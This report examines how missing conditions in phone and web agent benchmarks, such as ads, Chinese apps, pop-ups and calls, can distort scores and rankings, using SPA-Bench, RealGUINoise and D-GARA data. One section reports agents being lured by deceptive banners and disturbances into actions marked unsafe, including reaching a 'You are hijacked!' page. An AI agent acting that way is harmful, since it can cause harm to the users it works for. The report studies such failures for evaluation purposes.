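# Coverage limits of agent benchmarks: how missing ads, languages, apps and agents can mislead comparisons

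## How phone and computer agents are tested, and what the tests left out

In this report, an AI agent is a program that operates a phone, computer or website for someone. The user makes a request, such as "turn on airplane mode", and the agent taps, scrolls and types until it finishes or runs out of attempts. Researchers compare agents by giving them all the same fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, and counting how many each one completes.

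Such a comparison depends on what the tasks contain. Phones in daily use run in many languages, carry commercial apps that show ads, and interrupt their users with calls and pop-ups. Many benchmarks have used clean English screens and a short list of apps that work predictably. Conditions are features of the test environment that can vary, such as language, type of app and the presence of ads. A benchmark's coverage is the range of conditions and agents it includes.

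### One task, step by step

*MobileAgentBench* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of creating a task named "Laundry" in a calendar app, which can be done in four actions. The agent presses the add button, chooses "task", types the name and presses save.

At each step, the agent works from a screenshot of the current screen, the screen's accessibility tree, or both. The accessibility tree is a structured text list of on-screen elements that the operating system exposes to software. Each entry gives an element's text, its position and whether it responds to a tap. Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Weakness of Large Language Model Agents*, measured an average of more than 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) per screen across eight popular apps. They had to compress the lists before a model could use them.

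The agent picks one action based on the instruction and the current screen, the device carries it out, and a new screen comes back. *LlamaTouch* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes this cycle as repeating until the agent considers the task complete. The agent may stop too early or continue after finishing, so benchmarks also limit the number of steps. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2025) typically allows twice as many steps as human annotators needed.

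An agent consists of a base model, which is the language or vision-language model that makes the decisions, and a scaffold, which is the program around it that supplies observations, tools, prompts and retries. In M3A, an agent built by Rawles and colleagues, the scaffold gives the model a list of screen elements and some guidelines for operating a phone, then prompts it for an action and a reason. After each action, the scaffold shows the model the screen before and after and prompts it for a short summary of what happened, which serves as the agent's memory.

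Changing either the model or the scaffold can change an agent's score. With GPT-4 Turbo as its model and the accessibility tree as its input, M3A completed 30.6% of the AndroidWorld tasks. M3A-Simple, which omits the guidelines and the look back, completed 19.8% with the same model. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro in the full scaffold caused nearly the same drop, to 19.4%. It is therefore risky to credit a score to the model or the scaffold alone.

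### Live tests and recorded screens

Agents are usually measured by their success rate, the number of tasks completed divided by the number attempted. Researchers have used quite different methods to decide what counts as completed.

The cheaper way to test agents uses recordings. A person carries out each task once while software stores every screen and action. The agent then sees the stored screens and predicts the next action for each, and its score is the share of predictions that match what the person did. But most tasks have more than one right path. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent reserving a rental car on Expedia can apply three search filters in any order, but the recording holds only one order. Typing "Excel" into an app store instead of "Microsoft Excel" finds the same app but doesn't match the recording. If an agent leaves the recorded path, there is no stored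 screen to show it next, so the test cannot show whether it would have noticed a mistake and recovered.

In a live test, the agent operates a real phone or an emulator, which is a software copy of one, and the benchmark checks the result. AndroidWorld is a live test with 116 tasks in 20 apps. Each task is a template that the software fills with new details, such as a name, date or message, whenever it runs. Before each task, the software resets the device to a known state, with the clock set to the same minute of October 15, 2023. Afterwards, it checks the result mostly by inspecting the phone's files, databases and settings. If the task was to send a text message, for example, it looks for that text and phone number in the message database.

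Some benchmarks combine live testing with recorded answers. AndroidArena, the benchmark of Xing and colleagues, lets the agent act on a live Android system but compares its actions with a recorded sequence, allowing extra steps. Wang and colleagues point out that this method can pass an agent that failed the task. Suppose the task is to get from page 1 to page 3, and the recording shows two presses of "next". An agent that presses "next", "previous" and "next" ends up on page 2 but passes, because its actions include the two recorded presses.

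An agent's score can depend heavily on the test method. In *SPA-Bench*, Chen, Yuen and colleagues (2025) ran live tests of four agents whose models were specially trained to operate screens. Earlier studies had reported high scores for these agents at matching recorded actions, but they completed only between 1.0% and 3.7% of live tasks within a single app. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to matching rules that are lenient about position. A tap could count as correct if it landed within 14% of the screen distance from the recorded one, which on a real phone is often the wrong button.

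### A score, a gap and a ranking

Readers draw claims of different strength from the same results. On AndroidWorld, M3A completed 30.6% of tasks and SeeAct, an agent that Rawles and colleagues adapted from the web to Android, completed 15.5%. A reader might conclude that M3A can do about three in ten everyday phone tasks (an absolute score), that it leads SeeAct by 15 percentage points (a gap), or only that it is the better of the two (a ranking).

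A missing condition does not affect the agents' scores, the gap between them and their order equally. Suppose that ads, had the test included them, would have made every agent fail half the tasks it now completes. Both reported scores would then be far too high and the gap would shrink to between seven and eight points, but M3A would still come first. If ads lowered each agent's score by ten points, the reported scores would again be wrong, but the gap would stay the same. The order changes only when the condition hurts the leader much more than its rival. For example, if M3A lost 20 points and SeeAct lost 3, they would score 10.6% and 12.5%. This difference in how much a condition hurts or helps each agent is called an agent-by-condition interaction. If the agents are far enough apart, a test can rank them correctly even when every score is wrong.

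Agents' scores are often close together. Scores on AndroidWorld have risen a lot since M3A, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *AndroidWorld* page, which collects per-task results that developers have published, lists AutoDevice at 94.8%, DroidRun at 91.4% and FinalRun at 76.7%. The top two are 3.4 points apart, or four of the 116 tasks. When Rawles and colleagues ran M3A three times with different random details in the tasks, it scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%, a spread of nearly seven points. A four-task lead is therefore weak evidence for ranking one agent above another, even without added ads or a change of language.

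### The complaint in SPA-Bench

The best-known account of what phone benchmarks had left out comes from SPA-Bench, which Chen and colleagues first posted in October 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They wrote that earlier work dealt mainly with system apps and Google's own apps in English, which are "often free from distractions like ads and pop-ups". They also wrote that studies usually compared fewer than five agents, some of them close variants of a single agent.

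A system app, such as Settings or Clock, comes with the device or its operating system. A third-party app, commercial or open-source, is made by another company or developer. The table below gives the marks and counts that Chen and colleagues used to support their complaint. Its last column comes from each benchmark's own paper. The agent counts leave out agents that differ only in their base model.

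| Benchmark | Third-party apps | Chinese apps | Tasks | Agents | Apps, as its own paper describes them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidArena | no | no | 221 | 1 | 13 pre-installed Google apps |
| AndroidWorld | yes | no | 116 | 3 | 20 open-source and built-in apps |
| LlamaTouch | yes | no | 495 | 4 | 57 apps, including Instagram and Amazon |
| B-MoCA | no | no | 60 | 3 | common apps such as Chrome and Calendar |
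| MobileAgentBench | no | no | 100 | 5 | 10 open-source apps from one project |
| SPA-Bench | yes | yes | 340 | 11 | 39 English and 29 Chinese apps |

AndroidArena fits the complaint about narrow coverage of apps and agents almost exactly. Its apps all come from Google, and Xing and colleagues tested only one scaffold, with several base models. The complaint about apps doesn't fit LlamaTouch well. Its 496 tasks, by its own count, include shopping on Walmart and booking through Expedia, and Chen and colleagues themselves list it as having third-party apps.

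Chen and colleagues rightly give AndroidWorld the same mark. Only six of its twenty apps, among them Settings, Contacts and Chrome, come with the device. The others are open-source programs such as the VLC media player, and none of them needs a login or keeps its data on a remote server. AndroidWorld has no commercial third-party apps. Chen and colleagues' criticism fits AndroidWorld better elsewhere in their paper, where they list open-source apps alongside system and Google apps as the simple kind that earlier tests relied on. Whether open-source apps are simpler is debatable. Rawles and colleagues found that they often gave agents more trouble than popular apps would, because their interfaces are less polished and offer fewer shortcuts.

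The mark against MobileAgentBench is harder to defend. Its ten apps come from Simple Mobile Tools, an independent open-source project, so they are third-party apps by the definition above. AndroidWorld was marked "yes" partly because of apps from the same family, such as Simple Calendar Pro. The complaint about ads is fair, since Wang and colleagues chose these apps partly because they come "without any advertisements or unnecessary permissions".

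B-MoCA (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2024, *Benchmarking Mobile Device Control Agents across Diverse Configurations*) used no Chinese apps, but it varied the phone's language, icon positions, text size and wallpaper. Some test devices were set to Korean or Egyptian Arabic. A column headed "Chinese app" does not record the variation in phone language. The row in the table also describes the benchmark's first version, which defined 60 tasks and reported results on six. A later version has 131 tasks, some of them in third-party apps such as Wikipedia.

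Four of the five earlier benchmarks include fewer than five agents, and MobileAgentBench includes exactly five. Some of these agents are variants of others. M3A-Simple is M3A with pieces removed, and two of the three kinds of agent in B-MoCA differ mainly in whether the model receives a screenshot as well as text. Overall, the complaint is well supported on ads, Chinese apps and the number of agents compared, and weakest on third-party apps.

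### What SPA-Bench added, and what is still missing

Chen and colleagues divided their 340 tasks evenly between English and Chinese, with 150 single-app tasks and 20 cross-app tasks in each language. Of the apps used, 58 are third-party. The single-app tasks come in sets of three that grow harder. In the food-delivery app Deliveroo, the easy task is to get the search results for McDonald's. The middle task is to open a McDonald's restaurant's page and search there for fries, and the hard task adds putting one small and two medium portions in the basket and viewing the basket. Easy tasks generally take fewer than five actions and hard ones fewer than fifteen. Cross-app tasks involve two apps, or three at the harder level. In one, the agent has to find a job on LinkedIn and record the company's name in a notes app.

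The eleven agents cover all the common ways of observing a screen, with some reading only text, some only screenshots and some both. They are less varied than they might seem, because seven of them ran on the same base model, GPT-4o, and some are closely related. M3A was tested along with its text-only counterpart, T3A, and MobileAgent along with its successor, MobileAgentV2.

The even split by language also does not isolate the effect of language, because the Chinese tasks take place in Chinese apps, which according to Chen and colleagues tend to have busier layouts and more ads and pop-ups. M3A completes 64.0% of the English single-app tasks and 44.7% of the Chinese ones, but the gap could come from the language, the apps, the interruptions or a combination of them.

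Later benchmarks have filled only some of the gaps. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests disturbances that clean benchmarks omit, adding 42 kinds, including pop-ups, incoming calls and delayed loading, to 207 tasks on websites and phones. However, Wu and colleagues describe the benchmark as primarily in English, and its phone tasks run only on Android. The phone part includes only 35 of the tasks and two of the seven agents. Wu and colleagues create the phone disturbances by editing an app's source code, so they can use only apps whose code they can obtain. They also had to leave out agents built into companies' own commercial products, because those products do not allow controlled testing.

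## When missing conditions change a comparison, and when they do not

An agent's benchmark score is an average over the conditions in the tasks, weighted by each condition's share of the tasks, so a missing condition has zero weight. We can use simple algebra to work out when leaving out a condition distorts a comparison between two agents.

### A score as a weighted average

Suppose that some tasks take place in English apps and the rest in Chinese apps. Call an agent's success rates on them E and C, and let w be the share of Chinese tasks. Then:

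score = (1 − w) × E + w × C

For an English-only benchmark, w is 0. SPA-Bench has 150 single-app tasks in each language, so w is 0.5 for those tasks. With more than two conditions, the formula has one term for each, and the weights still add up to 1. No set of weights is right for everyone. For example, someone who uses only English apps doesn't need a test to include Chinese ones.

Now compare two agents, A and B. Let G be A's lead over B on English tasks, and let I, the agent-by-condition interaction, be the amount by which that lead shrinks on Chinese tasks. On the mixture of tasks:

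A's lead = G − w × I

If both agents lose the same number of points on Chinese tasks, I is zero and the lead is G at any weight, although both scores fall. If I is not zero, the lead depends on the mixture. The agents swap places when w × I exceeds G, which happens when w exceeds G / I. If I is smaller than G, A stays ahead at every mixture, even if all the tasks are Chinese.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how much an untested condition could matter. On AndroidWorld, AutoDevice leads DroidRun by 3.4 points. If DroidRun were ten points better than AutoDevice in apps with ads, I in the formula would be 13.4 points, and DroidRun would overtake AutoDevice once such apps made up about 25% of the tasks. If AutoDevice's lead were 20 points instead, with the same ten-point disadvantage in apps with ads, DroidRun would not overtake it until those apps made up 67% of the tasks.

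Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply the same reasoning to agent leaderboards and add that all the agents must face the same conditions with the same weights. In SPA-Bench, the agent T3A beats SeeAct in both languages, but SeeAct's English score (39.3%) is higher than T3A's Chinese score (38.0%). A leaderboard that compared those two scores would rank the weaker agent first, even without an interaction between agent and language.

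### English and Chinese tasks in SPA-Bench

Chen and colleagues report success rates for all eleven agents in each language. Multiplying the rates by 150 gives the number of tasks each agent completed.

| Agent | English tasks completed | Chinese tasks completed | Change in tasks | Rank, English → Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | 96 (64.0%) | 67 (44.7%) | −29 | 1 → 1 |
| T3A | 73 (48.7%) | 57 (38.0%) | −16 | 2 → 3 |
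| MobileAgentV2 | 65 (43.3%) | 66 (44.0%) | +1 | 3 → 2 |
| SeeAct | 59 (39.3%) | 49 (32.7%) | −10 | 4 → 4 |
| MobileAgent | 58 (38.7%) | 36 (24.0%) | −22 | 5 → 6 |
| AppAgent | 51 (34.0%) | 37 (24.7%) | −14 | 6 → 5 |
| AutoDroid | 49 (32.7%) | 28 (18.7%) | −21 | 7 → 7 |
| OdysseyAgent | 8 (5.3%) | 3 (2.0%) | −5 | 8 → 9 |
| CogAgent | 4 (2.7%) | 4 (2.7%) | 0 | 9 → 8 |
| DigiRL | 3 (2.0%) | 0 (0%) | −3 | 10 → 11 |
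| Auto-UI | 2 (1.3%) | 1 (0.7%) | −1 | 11 → 10 |

M3A leads MobileAgentV2 by 20.7 points in English and by 0.7 points, a single task, in Chinese. Because it leads in both languages, M3A stays ahead at every mixture of the two, despite an interaction of 20 points. But someone who had seen only the English results would wrongly expect a large lead in Chinese apps too.

Harder tasks would explain part of the shrinkage. Together, the seven agents that ran on GPT-4o completed about 25% fewer tasks in Chinese than in English. If each of them had lost 25% of its English successes, M3A would still have led MobileAgentV2 by about 16 points. The lead fell further, to less than one point, because M3A lost 30% of its successes and MobileAgentV2 lost none.

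T3A and MobileAgentV2 do change places. T3A is eight tasks ahead in English and nine behind in Chinese, so G is 8, I is 17, and MobileAgentV2 moves ahead once Chinese tasks make up more than 8/17, or about 47%, of the weight. SPA-Bench's even split is just past that point, and MobileAgentV2 leads the overall single-app results by one task in 300. If the benchmark had been 55% English, T3A would have held second place with the same success rates in each language.

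All three agents used GPT-4o, so its weaker Chinese can't by itself explain why they fared so differently. T3A's scaffold gives the model only the accessibility tree, while MobileAgentV2's gives it screenshots and the text recognised in them. Chen and colleagues suggest that overly complex trees in Chinese apps may have hurt T3A. Its input averaged 22,000 tokens per step in those apps, compared with 12,400 for MobileAgentV2. But T3A's input already averaged 19,700 tokens in English apps, and the increase in Chinese apps was similar for both agents, at about 12% for T3A and 11% for MobileAgentV2, so length alone is a weak explanation. Ads and busier layouts in the Chinese apps may also have affected the agents unequally.

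### Allowing for chance

A different set of 150 tasks would have given somewhat different scores. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which is roughly how far a score tends to be from the score on an unlimited number of similar tasks. For a success rate p on n tasks, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, or about 4 percentage points for each of these three agents.

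The change in M3A's lead combines four success rates, two for each agent. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the change is about 8 points. The 20-point change is about 2.5 standard errors, and chance would produce a change at least that large in roughly one of 80 comparisons. The gap between T3A and MobileAgentV2 changes by 11.3 points, or 1.4 standard errors, and chance would produce a change at least that large about one time in six. Neither T3A's lead in English nor MobileAgentV2's lead in Chinese is much more than one standard error.

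However, the errors are not independent, because the three tasks in each SPA-Bench set share an app and often their opening steps. An agent that gets stuck early can fail the whole set. If the three results always matched, 150 tasks would provide only as much information as 50, and the change in M3A's lead would fall to about 1.4 standard errors. On the other hand, both agents attempt the same tasks, and a task that is hard for both lowers both scores without affecting the gap, so the gap is more certain than the calculation assumes. M3A and MobileAgentV2 also show the largest change of any pair in the table. With 21 possible pairs among the seven GPT-4o agents, the largest change will look unusual even if all the changes are due to chance.

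Of the two results, M3A's shrinking lead still has the stronger support, though the figure of 2.5 overstates how strong that support is. It is unknown whether T3A and MobileAgentV2 actually swap places.

### The order of all eleven agents

Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 for exact opposites to 1 for a perfect match. The most common version, Spearman's, takes the difference d between each agent's two ranks and computes 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n³ − n), where n is the number of agents. Between English and Chinese, eight of the eleven agents move by one place and the other three keep their rank, so the sum of d² is 8 and the correlation is 0.96. Chen and colleagues give CogAgent's English score as 2.0% elsewhere in their paper, which would tie it with DigiRL and make the correlation 0.95.

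By this measure, the missing language hardly affects the order, even though the average score of the seven GPT-4o agents falls from 43% to 32% and the leader's margin over MobileAgentV2 almost disappears. But much of the 0.96 comes from pairs of agents whose scores are too far apart for them to plausibly swap places. In either language, the four agents with specially trained models completed at most eight tasks, and the other seven completed at least 28. Pairs with one agent from each group make up 28 of the 55 possible pairs. Of the other 27 pairs, four swapped places.

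The correlation also depends on which agents are included. It is 0.93 among the seven GPT-4o agents and 0.5 among the top three. An English-only test would have been reliable for choosing between AutoDroid and Auto-UI, but not between T3A and MobileAgentV2, which is closer to the choice a buyer or researcher would face. With so few agents, even a high correlation is uncertain.

### Image classifiers that kept their order

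The best evidence that rankings hold when the test changes comes from image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph to a category such as "dog" or "truck". Researchers had compared them for years on the same two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the classifiers barely changed.

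The old and new accuracies lay close to a straight line. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was about 1.11 times the old one, minus 20.2 points. Any rule of this form with a positive multiplier preserves the classifiers' order, however many points it subtracts, but it can change the gaps between them. A multiplier of 1.11 turns a 10-point lead into about 11 points, and the CIFAR-10 multiplier of 1.69 turns it into about 17. The new images therefore lowered accuracy less for classifiers that were already ahead.

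Even this stable ranking changed where classifiers were nearly tied. The classifier ranked first on ImageNet, with 82.9%, fell to third, and the one ranked fourth, with 82.5%, rose to first. Both scored 72.2% on the new images.

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tried a much larger change. They collected web images for 1,000 categories that do not appear in ImageNet, choosing the images by their captions, with no human checking of the labels. The new images were so unlike ImageNet's that a classifier could tell which collection an image came from 97% of the time. When they trained nine well-known classifier designs from scratch on the new images, the best accuracy was about 60%, compared with 85% on ImageNet, but all nine designs ranked in the same order. Each design's improvement over AlexNet, the oldest, was also nearly the same on both collections.

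These results have persuaded some researchers to treat rankings as the main product of a benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes this case for ImageNet, whose rankings largely carry over to other collections of images even though its scores do not do so reliably. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) shows limits to this agreement. It compared classifiers on collections that people had gathered for practical purposes, not from the web. For four of them, including photographs of diseased cassava plants, average accuracy on the other practical collections predicted the order of the classifiers better than ImageNet accuracy did.

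### Why agents might differ

As with image classifiers, a better base model tends to help agents with many kinds of task, so an agent that is strong in English apps is likely to be fairly strong in Chinese apps. The table above fits this expectation.

The two classifier studies are still an imperfect guide to agents. Recht and colleagues tested existing classifiers without retraining them, but on new images from the same sources as the old ones. Salaudeen and Hardt changed the images drastically, but they retrained every design on the new ones before testing. An agent that meets an unfamiliar app or language can face a large change without being retrained for it.

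That preparation appears to matter a great deal. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 language models on 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of models keep the same order. With the models as released, the average tau between two benchmarks was 0.52, so about 76% of pairs kept their order. After every model was given the same training for each benchmark, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Some models have seen more material like a given test than others have. This is an interaction in the sense used above, and equal training removes much of it. People who use an agent get it as released, so the lower figure is more relevant to them.

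Test size is another difference. Recht and colleagues had 10,000 new ImageNet images, enough to estimate each classifier's accuracy to within about one percentage point. With 150 tasks, the equivalent margin is about eight points. Even if the true ranking of agents were as stable as that of classifiers, their measured ranking would change more from one test to the next.

### Tests on agents since 2025

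*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence about agents. Ndzomga tested whether a small selection of tasks could stand in for a full benchmark, using eight benchmarks of coding, web browsing and other work. In one test, Ndzomga chose the tasks using every scaffold except one, then tried to predict how agents with the remaining scaffold would do on the full set. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the rank correlation between predicted and actual order was 0.92. Predictions of the scores were much worse, accounting for only 65% of the variation between agents. Other tests, including one that predicted newer agents from older ones, gave rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.96.

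Ndzomga explains the result by a straight-line relationship between scores. If a change of setting multiplies every score by the same positive number and adds or subtracts a constant, the order stays right even though the scores are wrong. But this result is about using fewer tasks, not about missing conditions. The selected tasks were part of the benchmark whose ranking they predicted, so they shared its language, software and way of judging success. If a benchmark has no ads, a version shortened in this way can preserve its ranking without showing how agents handle ads.

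Agreement was weaker when the tasks themselves were new. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 149 teams, whose agents handled industrial maintenance problems. The correlation between ranks on the public and hidden tests was 0.69 for 20 teams in the planning part and −0.13 for 13 teams in the execution part. With only 13 teams, the true execution correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45. The planning result is also hard to interpret because the 20 teams had only eight different public scores. Contestants may also have tuned their agents to the public test, which would weaken the correlation even if the two tests covered identical conditions.

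Patel and colleagues also cite Exgentic, in which Bandel and colleagues ran general-purpose agents on six quite different benchmarks. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes it as a comparison of five agent designs and five base models. Rank correlations between benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Moving an agent to another kind of work is a bigger change than adding pop-ups to the same tasks, so a single missing condition would probably disrupt rankings less than these figures suggest.

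Random error can also make the correlation between two tests look low. *STRABLE* (2026), which covers learning from data tables, proves that two independent benchmarks of the same size tend to disagree with each other more than either disagrees with the ranking that unlimited data would give, because each adds its own random error. Two small agent tests may therefore correlate only modestly even if each is closer to that ideal ranking than to the other test's ranking.

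*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) measured interactions more directly by comparing coding agents on original tasks and on altered versions with the same meaning, using four base models, two scaffolds and two benchmarks. Of the 16 combinations, 13 did worse on the altered tasks, and the largest drop was 6.7 points. No model was consistently the most robust. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, the Qwen model had the smallest drop of the four models with one scaffold (0.2 points) and the largest with the other (5.2 points).

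Interactions of that size could easily reorder agents three points apart, but not agents twenty points apart. Some of the apparent inconsistency may also be noise, since only six of the 16 drops were clearly different from zero.

Adding more tasks of the same kind reduces noise but leaves the interaction where it was. Hardy and colleagues show this with a measure of reliability that runs from 0 to 1. In simplified form, it is:

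reliability = D / (D + X/c + T/n)

D is the variation due to lasting differences between base models, X is the variation due to interactions with a condition, and T is the variation due to the choice of tasks and random error. c is the number of conditions tested, and n is the number of tasks. As n grows, T/n approaches zero, but X/c shrinks only when more conditions are tested.

Hardy and colleagues studied one condition, the choice of scaffold. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on websites, they estimated a reliability of 0.148 for ranking base models, which an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise only to 0.153. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. On every benchmark they examined, the scores were substantially less reliable than the ranking, so a reliable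 ranking did not guarantee reliable scores.

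## Ads, pop-ups and other interruptions

A distraction here means an ad, pop-up, notice, call or similar interruption that is neither part of the task nor an attack. Distractions are among the easiest to test of the conditions that clean benchmarks leave out. A researcher can run a task on a clean screen, run it again with a pop-up, and compare the results.

Several teams made this comparison in 2025 and 2026. Interruptions lowered almost every score. Their effect on the agents' rankings varied much more, from a few swaps between closely ranked agents to one agent falling from first place to seventh.

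### How an interruption breaks a run

In the "Laundry" task from earlier, suppose a pop-up with a request to rate the calendar app covers the add button. If the agent taps where the button was, it hits the pop-up instead. To finish the task, the agent has to notice the pop-up, close it and continue where it left off.

Timing can make this harder. A model needs a moment to choose an action, so the agent always acts on a slightly outdated view of the screen. If the pop-up appears in that moment, the agent makes a tap it chose for the previous screen, which is now the wrong action.

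An agent's memory can go out of date too. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind SPA-Bench) interrupted Android agents with events such as crashes and low-battery warnings. In one run, an app crashed after GPT-4o had typed a search term. GPT-4o reopened the app and returned to the search page, but then pressed the search button without retyping the term. Its action history still listed the typing, but the search box now held only a suggested keyword, and the task failed.

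Many interruptions also include something to click or tap. The RealGUINoise benchmark by Wu and colleagues adds disturbances to websites and phone apps. In one example, an agent had to search an online shop for a white dress, but it clicked a deceptive banner and ended up on another page. It then looked for "white dress" in the page's source code, tried "dress" alone, and finally went back to the ordinary search, but by then it had used all ten of its steps.

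Even an interruption that the agent handles well uses up steps. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten purpose-built websites, with a limit of 100 steps per task. Pop-ups lengthened the average run from 62 steps to 73. People completed every task with or without pop-ups, but pop-ups increased the steps they needed from 7.0 to 9.7. A tight limit can turn such extra steps into failures. If a benchmark allows twice as many steps as a person needs, the four-step "Laundry" task has a limit of eight. Two pop-ups that each take two attempts to close would use all four spare steps.

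Some interruptions take the agent out of the app. In one D-GARA scenario, the navigation app Amap asks for permission to use the phone's location. If the agent accepts, the phone's settings open and the agent has to navigate back to Amap. If it refuses, the app closes.

Chen and colleagues measured how much worse agents do when a pop-up can't simply be dismissed. Some of their dialogs had two buttons, such as "Install Now" and "Close", and others had only the harder option. Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 96% of the tasks it could do without interruptions when the dialogs had two buttons, but 41% when they had one. AgentCPM-GUI, a model trained to operate phones, fell from 82% to 9%. A benchmark in which every pop-up has a close button therefore mainly tests whether agents can find that button, and may miss much larger differences in how well they return to the task after taking the harder option.

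### The same tasks with and without interruptions

RealGUINoise has the widest range of disturbances and compares the most varied agents. Wu and colleagues ran each task in a clean version and a disturbed one, three times each, with at most ten steps per run. The 172 web tasks use saved copies of sites such as Amazon, the BBC and YouTube. The 35 phone tasks use five open-source apps, for weather, nearby places, videos, shopping and public transport. Six of the seven agents ran on GPT-5.5, and Claude Computer Use ran on Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 was also used to judge whether each run had succeeded, and its verdicts matched those of human judges in about 94% of a sample.

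All seven agents completed fewer tasks with disturbances. Wu and colleagues report each loss as a percentage of the agent's score on clean tasks. The losses ranged from 13.8% for OpenManus, a web agent, to 78.6% for AppAgent, a phone agent. Among the five web agents, Self-Operating Computer scored highest on both clean tasks (85.6%) and disturbed ones (71.4%), so the clean results alone would have identified the best web agent. WebVoyager had the largest relative loss of the five, 42.9%, as its score fell from 31.3% to 17.9%.

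The two phone agents, Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent, tied when tested without disturbances, each completing 14 of the 35 tasks (40.0%). With disturbances, Mobile-Agent-E completed nine (25.7%) and AppAgent three (8.6%). Both ran on GPT-5.5, so the base model does not explain the difference.

A difference of six tasks could still be partly luck. How surprising it is depends on how many tasks both agents completed. If Mobile-Agent-E's nine successes included all three of AppAgent's, two equally good agents would produce such a lopsided result about 3% of the time. If the two agents had no successes in common, the chance would be about 15%.

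The type of disturbance mattered a great deal. Wu and colleagues sort their 42 kinds into four categories:

| Category | What changes | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | when something appears or becomes available, as with calls and delays | 35.3% |
| Logical | what the content means, as with misleading or contradictory labels | 26.7% |
| Behavioural | how the interface responds to the agent's actions | 23.1% |
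| Visual | what the screen looks like, including what covers it | 16.0% |

The visual category in the last row includes cookie banners, autoplaying videos and full-screen promotions, but also small type, tight line spacing and text shadows, which are not distractions. The row therefore doesn't isolate the harm done by pop-ups. Effects varied far more between individual disturbances than between categories. Greying and blurring the page had almost no effect. With any one of an incoming call, a notification banner or a second web page embedded in the first, the agents failed at everything they had succeeded at without it.

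The phone agents' losses fit this pattern. On tasks with visual disturbances, AppAgent lost 62.5% of its successes and Mobile-Agent-E lost 12.5%. Each agent had only 14 successes without disturbances, so each must have completed eight of these tasks at first. With the disturbances, AppAgent completed three of the eight and Mobile-Agent-E completed seven. Each agent had also completed six other tasks, to which Wu and colleagues then added calls, notifications or an unexpected keyboard. AppAgent failed all six of its tasks, while Mobile-Agent-E still completed two of its six.

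Disturbances also led agents to take actions that Wu and colleagues had marked as unsafe. A run counts as safe if the agent takes no such action and reaches no unsafe result, such as a page reading "You are hijacked!" that stands in for real harm. With disturbances, the safety score of Claude Computer Use fell from 98.6% to 78.6%, the largest drop among the web agents. Both phone agents were safe in every run without disturbances, but with them Mobile-Agent-E was safe in only 80.0% of runs and AppAgent in 54.3%. The score treats all unsafe runs alike, regardless of how many violations occurred or how serious they were, so it measures how often runs were unsafe but not how much damage the agent would have done.

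Even when agents succeeded both with and without disturbances, they seldom took the same steps. Wu and colleagues counted the steps they would have to change, add or remove to turn the clean run into the disturbed one. For these pairs, the average was 0.81 edits per step of the clean run. A test that compared an agent's actions with a recording would probably fail many of these successful runs.

The reported losses are probably smaller than those experienced by a user who asks an agent to do a task only once, because a task counted as completed if any of the three tries succeeded. Suppose pop-ups reduce an agent's chance of success on a single try from 50% to 25%, a relative loss of 50%. Its chance of at least one success in three tries falls from 87.5% to 57.8%, a relative loss of only 34%.

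### Screenshots and element lists

An agent that works from screenshots sees roughly what a person would see. The screenshot may show a pop-up covering a button, but the agent still has to interpret the image correctly and work out the exact position of a close button that may be very small. In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a desktop agent sometimes clicked on pop-ups even when the button it needed was in full view. Some obstacles don't appear in a screenshot. One RealGUINoise disturbance lays a transparent frame over a web page, so the page looks normal but the frame intercepts the clicks.

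Small type and poor contrast do not affect an agent that reads an accessibility tree or a similar list, but pop-ups and ads still can. The list may include a button covered by a pop-up, so the agent keeps trying to press it without success. An ad made of a single picture may add little or no text to the list, and the agent may then be unable to tell why the screen has stopped responding.

In D-GARA, Chen and colleagues tested two models in two settings. In the first, the model chose an action from the screenshot and got the element's position from a list. In the second, it had to work out the position from the screenshot alone.

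| Model and input | No interruptions | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, screenshot and list | 80.3% | 68.4% |
| AgentCPM-GUI, screenshot and list | 59.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, screenshot only | 45.3% | 41.3% |
| AgentCPM-GUI, screenshot only | 56.6% | 19.7% |

Gemini depended heavily on the list, whereas AgentCPM-GUI had learned to find positions without it. With the list, Gemini led on both clean and interrupted tasks. Without it, AgentCPM-GUI led by 11 points on clean tasks and trailed by 22 points on interrupted ones. AgentCPM-GUI would therefore have ranked above Gemini only on a benchmark with clean, screenshot-only tasks.

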